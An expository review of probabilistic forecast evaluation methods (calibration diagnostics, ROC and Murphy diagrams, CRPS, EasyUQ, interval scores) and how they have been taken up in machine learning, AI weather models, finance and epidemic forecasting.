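In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) recommend a "triptych" of plots. Unlike numbers such as MCB, the plots show where on the probability scale a forecast goes wrong and for which users it matters. The CORP diagram shows calibration, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows discrimination, and the Murphy diagram shows overall performance for users with different costs of false alarms and missed events.

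To draw a ROC curve, an analyst chooses a threshold and predicts the event whenever the forecast exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of events predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events wrongly predicted as events. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. In the five-case example, the forecasts rank five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.83. Halving every forecast would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration, so analysts need a reliability diagram as well as the curve.

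Dimitriadis and colleagues gave some mathematical support for the choice of plots by proving that if two forecasts are both calibrated, their ROC curves cross the same number of times as their Murphy curves. So if one of the two has the higher ROC curve throughout, it is at least as good for all users, however they weigh false alarms against missed events.

The group tried the plots on solar flare forecasts for 577 days in 2016 and 2017. A forecast from the Korean Space Weather Agency had a Brier score of 0.184, and one from Trinity College Dublin had 0.193. The Korean forecast was well calibrated (miscalibration, or MCB, of 0.007) but discriminated poorly (discrimination, or DSC, of 0.035). The Dublin forecast was less well calibrated (MCB 0.034) but discriminated better (DSC 0.052). Recalibration could lower the Dublin score to about 0.159 but the Korean score only to 0.176, so the Dublin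 forecast had more potential despite its worse score.

For contests with many entrants, they plot each entrant's DSC against its MCB. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data on children and their families to predict, among other things, which of 1,103 families would face eviction. The organizers had concluded that machine learning barely improved on simple benchmarks. The plot supports this, but it also shows that some teams discriminated better than the benchmarks and lost part of that advantage through poor calibration. The benchmarks were well calibrated but had almost no discrimination. For a second outcome, participation in job training, no team beat the benchmarks.

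### From yes-or-no events to numbers

For a yes-or-no event, calibration has a single meaning. For a number it has several, and Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, worked out which of them imply which. Auto-calibration implies both probabilistic calibration and "marginal" calibration, which requires the average forecast probability of staying below any threshold to match the actual frequency. The reverse is false, even for a forecast that passes both weaker checks. They prove it with an example that translates easily into rainfall. Suppose a forecaster issues these three forecasts equally often:

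| Forecast chance of dry, light rain, heavy rain | Actual frequency |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Each category has an average forecast probability of one third and happens a third of the time, so the forecasts are marginally calibrated. They are also probabilistically calibrated, because the errors cancel. Yet all three forecasts are wrong, and someone who relied on the first would expect heavy rain on 25% of days but see it on 40%.

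Gneiting and Resin therefore suggest checking calibration for whatever a user takes from the forecast, such as its mean, a quantile or the probability of exceeding a threshold. Auto-calibration guarantees calibration for each of these, but not for the variance. Suppose each outcome is normal with variance 1 around a mean that changes from case to case, and a forecaster always reports the right distribution. The stated variance is always 1, but the outcomes taken together have a variance greater than 1 because the means vary too.

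Pooling also works for means and quantiles, so the same diagrams and split of the score apply to models that predict numbers. The ratio (DSC − MCB)/UNC generalizes R², the measure of how much variation a regression explains.

The ROC curve applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, so to use it for patients' survival times, researchers had to pick a cut-off such as four years. In *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, Gneiting and Walz (2019) instead draw a ROC curve for every possible cut-off, show the curves in sequence as a "movie" and average them into one universal curve. The area under that curve is the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA).

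In a three-day example, the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 mm of rain and the forecasts are 5, 9 and 7 mm. If the event is at least 2 mm of rain, both days with the event have higher forecasts than the day without it, so the AUC is 1. If the event is at least 3 mm, the forecast for the day with the event is 7 mm, which is higher than 5 but lower than 9, so the AUC is 0.5. The two cut-offs have equal weight here, so the CPA is the average of the two AUCs, 0.75. In longer records, cut-offs near the middle of the outcomes get more weight. With these weights and no ties, CPA equals (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure from 1904. For yes-or-no outcomes, CPA equals the AUC.

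Gneiting and Walz used CPA to compare neural networks with physical weather models on three-day temperature forecasts from WeatherBench, a public test set. Every method did well in the tropics on the usual measure, root mean squared error, but only because temperatures there hardly change from day to day. All of them had low CPA there. CPA should accompany an error measure, because adding ten degrees to every forecast would leave CPA unchanged.

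### Scoring a list of labels

For classifiers that choose among thousands of labels, researchers mostly report accuracy, the share of cases in which the top label is right. Accuracy ignores the stated probabilities, but asking for a probability for every label may be impractical. Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, proposes scoring a short list of the most probable labels with their probabilities.

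The method divides the leftover probability equally among the unlisted labels and then applies an ordinary proper score, so lists, single answers and full distributions can be compared on one scale. For example, if a classifier choosing among four labels lists "cat" at 0.5 and "dog" at 0.2, each of the other two gets 0.15. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between probability and outcome over all the labels, so the list scores 0.335 if the answer is "cat", 0.935 if it is "dog" and 1.035 otherwise. A classifier that gives single answers scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, so its average score is twice its error rate.

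If the probabilities in the example are correct, the list has an expected score of 0.665, where lower is better, compared with 0.667 for listing only "cat" at 0.5 and 1 for the bare answer "cat". Longer lists never do worse on average if their probabilities are correct, but the gain can be tiny, so there is little reason to pad them.

Resin also shows how an improper measure can mislead. When each case may have several labels, researchers often use the F1 score, which measures overlap between the predicted and true sets of labels, with higher scores being better. Suppose label 1 always appears with exactly one of four others, and the most likely pair is {1, 2}, at 28%. Label 1 never occurs alone, yet predicting it alone gives an expected F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.64 for predicting {1, 2}.

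### Who uses these tools in machine learning

The tools appear to have had little independent use in machine learning. One clear case is *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of two language models to predict whether a passage answers a question. Unanswerable questions kept their unhelpful passages in one version of the training data and had no passages in the other. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, keeping the passages improved the Brier score from 0.106 to 0.088. In the CORP decomposition, most of the gain came from discrimination, which rose from 0.152 to 0.167, while miscalibration differed by only 0.002. Further recalibration would therefore have recovered little of the gap. Zhang and colleagues treat the decomposition as purely descriptive because it uses the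 evaluation labels.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is much more common, but it depends on the choice of bins. It is the average gap between the mean forecast and the event frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of cases. In the five-case example, the ECE is 0.34 with five equal bins and 0.10 with two, if 0.5 goes into the lower bin. The triptych paper quotes a 2022 review's warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results" and recommends the MCB of the Brier score instead.

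Recent work on language models has mostly not followed that advice. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses binned reliability curves and ECE, *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) gives an ECE with each reliability diagram, and *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports ECE alongside the Brier score and the AUC. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applies isotonic regression to correct the models' stated confidence but still measures the result with ECE, which fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in one case. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) split the Brier score with Murphy's 1973 formula.

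Researchers who want to avoid bins can also use a rival method that draws a smooth curve through the outcomes. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) both use it. Unlike CORP, it doesn't require the curve to rise. The method normally sets the smoothing width automatically, though the second paper fixes it at 0.05.

The tools are used more in neighboring fields. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) connects a new calibration test to the MCB term. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which deals with insurance prices, uses Murphy diagrams but warns that noisy outcomes blur them. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses the whole triptych for weather forecasts. However, similar plots are not always a sign of the group's influence.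 *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) uses "Brier curves", which machine-learning researchers proposed in 2011, five years before Gneiting and his co-authors introduced the same curve as the Murphy diagram.

Software may partly explain the slow uptake. Most machine-learning researchers work in Python, but Dimitriadis and colleagues released the code for CORP and the triptych in R. CPA does have a Python version.

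## What has the group changed in weather, economic and epidemic forecasting?

Weather forecasters adopted the group's methods long before machine-learning researchers did. In 2005, Gneiting and three co-authors published ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a method for post-processing ensembles, which often have too little spread. For temperature, EMOS replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution whose mean is a + b × (ensemble mean) and whose standard deviation is c + d × (ensemble standard deviation). Forecasters choose the four coefficients that minimize the mean CRPS on past forecasts, so the score is used for training as well as evaluation.

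EMOS is still widely used. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), a study of record-breaking heat, applies it to the ECMWF ensemble because most weather centers correct their raw forecasts before issuing them.

### From four coefficients to a neural network

Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, replaced the EMOS formula with a small neural network. They trained it on ECMWF ensemble forecasts of temperature two days ahead at 537 German weather stations from 2007 to 2015 and tested it on 2016. The inputs were the ensemble's mean and standard deviation for temperature and many other variables, the station's position and altitude, and two numbers per station learned during training. The network output the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and training minimized that distribution's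 CRPS.

| Method | Mean CRPS in 2016 (°C) |
|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 |
| EMOS, same coefficients for all stations | 1.00 |
| EMOS, separate coefficients for each station | 0.90 |
| EMOS for each station, with further weather variables | 0.80 |
| Neural network with all inputs | 0.78 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. A network that used only the temperature forecasts scored 1.01, no better than plain EMOS, and the most elaborate EMOS version scored within 0.02 of the best network. That network had the best score at 73.5% of the stations, but its lead over that EMOS version was statistically significant at only about 30% of them. It also trained at least twice as fast.

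Rasp and Lerch called the CRPS a "non-standard choice" for training neural networks and knew of only one earlier example. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) credits them with introducing networks that post-process forecasts in this way, though Lerch also co-wrote that paper.

### A fair contest between AI and physics

AI models later began to replace physics-based weather models. The first successful ones, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, gave a single number for each variable, place and time. Researchers usually compared them with physics-based models by root mean squared error. This measure may favor the AI models, because developers can train them to minimize squared error, while physics-based models solve equations and have no such target.

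Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, use EasyUQ to convert every model's output into probability distributions and then compute the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022) introduced EasyUQ in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*. The method assumes only that a higher model output never makes a high outcome less likely.

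Suppose a model outputs 10, 12 and 14 degrees on three days, and the outcomes are 11, 10 and 15. For each threshold, EasyUQ marks an outcome 1 if it is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. For a threshold of 10, the marks are 0, 1, 0. The probability of an outcome at or below the threshold should not rise with the model output, so isotonic regression replaces the first two marks with their average, ½. For a threshold of 11, the marks are 1, 1, 0 and need no change. For 15, they are all 1. Together, these values give each of the first two days a distribution with half its probability on 10 and half on 11, while the third day gets 15 with certainty.

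The CRPS is 0.25 on each of the first two days and 0 on the third, so the average, which is the potential CRPS, is 0.17 degrees. A forecaster who gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third every day would score 1.11. The word "potential" fits because the method scores the distributions on the same outcomes it fits them to.

In everyday use, forecasters fit EasyUQ to past data instead. Walz and colleagues did this for three-day-ahead forecasts of upper-air temperature from ECMWF's high-resolution model (HRES), training on 2010 to 2016 and testing on 2017 and 2018. The single-number forecasts had a mean CRPS of 0.998 degrees, the EasyUQ distributions 0.736 and ECMWF's full ensemble 0.696. EasyUQ therefore achieved most of the ensemble's improvement with far less computing, since an ensemble typically takes 10 to 15 times the computing power of a single run. A rival method, conformal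 prediction, did about as well, at 0.731. For rain at Frankfurt airport one day ahead, however, EasyUQ scored 0.732 mm and conformal prediction 0.850, even after a correction to stop it predicting negative rainfall. EasyUQ also beat the raw ensemble's 0.752, though post-processing would have improved the ensemble too.

The comparison of AI and physics-based models covered 2020 forecasts of air pressure, temperature and wind speed near the surface, one to ten days ahead. When all the models started from the same ECMWF estimate of the atmosphere, GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for every variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally did better than HRES on pressure and wind but worse on temperature. When the AI models started from a different estimate, GraphCast still led on pressure and wind, but the temperature ranking depended on which estimate the forecasts were scored against.

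The potential CRPS for HRES was also close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, though slightly too optimistic one day ahead and too pessimistic after a week. This agreement supports using potential CRPS to estimate how good a full probabilistic forecast from a given model would be.

Like CPA, the potential CRPS depends only on the order of a model's outputs, so it misses constant biases. It also evaluates each place and variable separately, so it cannot detect physically impossible weather maps. Gneiting and colleagues accept that it is better in principle to announce an error measure in advance, and they offer the potential CRPS for cases where doing so would disadvantage some competitors. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) extends the method to extremes by using the threshold-weighted CRPS.

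### AI models that learn from the CRPS

Training on squared error also rewards blurred forecasts. If a storm may pass north or south of a city, a model that predicts the wrong side is penalized twice, once for the storm it predicted and once for the one it missed. A smooth average of the two outcomes has a lower expected squared error. ECMWF trained its single-forecast model, AIFS Single, on squared error, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

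For its AI ensemble, ECMWF turned to the CRPS. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, have the model produce two or four forecasts from the same starting conditions, with different random noise in each. With two members, the fair CRPS simplifies to

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|).

If the members are 18 and 22 degrees, the score is 0 when the outcome is 20 and 3 when it is 25. Any outcome between the two members gives a perfect score, but the model cannot deliberately place them on opposite sides of the outcome, because it draws each one independently. If it draws from too wide a distribution, both members too often land far from the outcome on the same side. Lang and colleagues train on the "almost fair" compromise, which puts 95% of the weight on the fair version and gives 0.05 instead of 0 when the outcome is 20.

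The resulting ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables, typically by 5 to 20% in the lower and middle atmosphere, but it could be worse in the stratosphere. According to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), ECMWF's AIFS ENS system uses this model.

Google also began training weather models on the CRPS. Its earlier *GenCast* was a diffusion model, which generates weather by gradually removing noise, and Google used the CRPS only to evaluate it. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the two-member fair CRPS. This model, which became WeatherNext 2, outperformed GenCast and produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) trained the successor to WeatherNext 2 on the CRPS too, and used the score as their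 main measure of quality. In a six-week test in summer 2026, WeatherNext 3 beat AIFS ENS by roughly 10% on upper-air variables in the first forecast week.

The first author is Stephan Rasp, who worked with Lerch in 2018, and the new model does the same job as their network. It learns directly from station measurements, and its temperature forecasts for stations absent from the training data needed no separate post-processing. At short lead times, these forecasts had a CRPS up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

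These papers mostly credit researchers outside the group for the CRPS. Lang and colleagues cite Hans Hersbach's 2000 paper for the score and Ferro and Martin Leutbecher for its fair version, and they cite nothing by Gneiting. Rasp and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Ferro and others for the CRPS, and mention Gneiting only for EMOS. Alet and colleagues do cite Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper, for the fact that the CRPS is strictly proper. The use of the CRPS in AI weather models is weak evidence of the group's influence, because meteorologists could get the score from their own field's literature.

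Training on the CRPS also has a known weakness in that it does not reward realistic patterns across a map, because the score is computed separately at each place and time. Individual WeatherNext 3 forecasts show faint hexagons that follow the model's internal grid, and sudden temperature jumps every six hours. Rasp and colleagues argue that the forecasts remain useful because most users work with medians and probabilities, where these flaws largely disappear.

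Gneiting and colleagues think that the unfair advantage AI models can gain from training on the score used to evaluate them is much less of a problem with the CRPS than with squared error. All strictly proper scores reward honest and informative distributions, which physics-based ensembles are also designed to produce. When forecasts are single numbers, different error measures can reward quite different forecasts.

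### Economic forecasts that no single measure can rank

Economists still use many single-number forecasts, such as the expected rate of inflation. If the number is supposed to be a mean, squared error is a consistent scoring function, since its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the mean. But there are infinitely many others, and they can disagree. If one forecaster says 2, another says 4 and the outcome is 3, three consistent functions for positive quantities give these scores, where x is the forecast and y the outcome:

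| Scoring function | Forecast 2 | Forecast 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (x − y)² | 1 | 1 |
| y/x − ln(y/x) − 1 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| y³ − x³ − 3x²(y − x) | 7 | 11 |

Lower scores are better, so the forecasts of 2 and 4 tie under the first function, 4 does better under the second, and 2 does better under the third.

Werner Ehm, Gneiting, Jordan and Krüger addressed this problem in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) by showing that every consistent scoring function for a mean is a weighted sum of "elementary" scores, one for each threshold θ. An elementary score is proportional to the distance from θ to the outcome if θ lies between the forecast and the outcome, and zero otherwise.

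These scores have an economic meaning. For example, an investor might buy an asset at price θ only if the forecast of its value is higher. If the asset turns out to be worth 3, an investor with a forecast of 2 and a price of 2.5 stays out and misses a gain of 0.5. With a forecast of 4 and a price of 3.5, the investor buys and loses 0.5.

A Murphy diagram plots the elementary score against θ. In the example, the curve for the forecast of 2 falls from 1 to 0 as θ goes from 2 to 3, and is zero elsewhere. The curve for the forecast of 4 rises from 0 to 1 as θ goes from 3 to 4. The curves cross at 3, so the forecast of 4 is better for investors facing low prices and the forecast of 2 is better for those facing high prices. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. The second function in the table has weights proportional to 1/θ², which emphasizes low thresholds, and the third has weights proportional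 to θ, which emphasizes high ones.

Analysts average the curves over many forecasts. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every consistent scoring function. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the scoring function. The diagrams are named after Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in 1977.

### Expected shortfall

Gneiting found that no scoring function is consistent for expected shortfall, which here means the average loss on the worst 10% of days. A short example shows why. Investment A loses 10 on 20% of days and nothing otherwise, so its expected shortfall is 10. Investment B loses 20 on 5% of days and nothing otherwise. It loses 20 on half of its worst 10% of days and nothing on the other half, so its expected shortfall is also 10.

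Suppose a coin toss decides each day whether a bank holds investment A or B. The bank then loses 20 on 2.5% of days and 10 on another 10%. Its worst 10% of days consist of the 2.5% with losses of 20 and another 7.5% with losses of 10, so the average loss on those days is 12.5. If a scoring function gave a forecast of 10 the best expected score for both A and B, it would also do so for the mixture, because the mixture's expected score is the average of the two. But the correct forecast for the mixture is 12.5, so no scoring function can give the correct forecast the best expected score in all three cases.

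Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel found a way out in 2016, which was to score expected shortfall together with value at risk, the loss that marks the start of the worst 10%. Value at risk is 10 for A and 0 for B, so the two investments no longer call for the same report. If v is the value at risk and L the loss, then

expected shortfall = v + E[max(L − v, 0)]/0.1.

Once v is known, expected shortfall is an ordinary mean, which evaluators can score.

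Many scoring functions are again consistent for the pair of value at risk and expected shortfall, and some of them mostly reward accurate forecasts of value at risk. Ziegel, Krüger, Jordan and a fourth co-author therefore extended the Murphy diagram in *Murphy Diagrams* (2017). They chose a group of scoring functions that emphasize expected shortfall, and their diagram shows whether one forecast is at least as good as another under every function in that group.

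In a 2018 paper on backtesting, Dimitriadis and Bayer used the joint approach to test a single bank's forecasts. They fitted a straight line relating the bank's forecasts to the expected shortfall of its actual returns. If the forecasts are right, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The calculation also has to estimate value at risk, but the bank only needs to supply its expected shortfall forecasts.

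### Scoring epidemic forecasts

In epidemic forecasting, the group's main contribution was a score for interval forecasts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from many research teams. The teams submitted intervals instead of full distributions, so the organizers could not use the logarithmic score, which earlier disease forecasting contests had used. Bracher, Ray and colleagues explained how to score such forecasts in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020).

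They started with the interval score, which Winkler proposed in 1972. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width, u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance adds 10 points. If the interval is 10 to 20 and the outcome is 23, the score is 10 + 10 × 3 = 40.

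With this penalty, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper end by one unit always worsens the score by one point, but improves it by ten points if the outcome lies above the interval. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher outcome exceeds 10%, so the best upper end is the value with exactly a 10% chance of a higher outcome. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

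The weighted interval score combines several intervals with the median forecast m. For K intervals, it is

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval. With a median of 15 and only the interval above, the result is (4 + 4)/1.5, or 5.33. Of this, 0.67 comes from the width of the interval and 4.67 from forecasting too low, so a team can see what went wrong. With many intervals, the score approximates the CRPS. A typical choice is eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, as in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026).

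Gneiting and Bracher also co-wrote the hub's main evaluation, which Cramer, Ray and colleagues published in 2022. It covered forecasts of US deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. An ensemble that combined the teams' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Only about two-thirds of the 27 individual models beat a simple baseline. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times larger than errors one week ahead.

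Researchers have continued to use the score since the pandemic's emergency phase ended. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) uses it, and *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the "de facto standard" for probabilistic forecasts of epidemics. The group's influence is clearer in epidemic forecasting than in AI weather forecasting, because its members helped design both the score and the evaluation that made it familiar.

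One objection is that large outbreaks dominate the average score. If the forecast is 1,000 to 2,000 cases and the outcome is 2,300, the interval score is 4,000, a hundred times the score in the earlier example, although the relative error is the same. A model's ranking may then depend on its forecasts for a few populous states at the peak of a wave.

In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023), Bosse, Bracher and colleagues responded by taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. In natural logarithms, both intervals have a width of 0.69 and both outcomes fall outside by 0.14, so both forecasts score 2.09. The score remains proper and reflects how well a model predicts the epidemic's growth rate. The original scale is more suitable for a hospital planner, who may care more about the absolute number of patients. In data from the European COVID-19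 Forecast Hub, the logarithmic scale changed the ranking of the models, penalizing them more for missing the start of a wave and less for missing the downturn after a peak.
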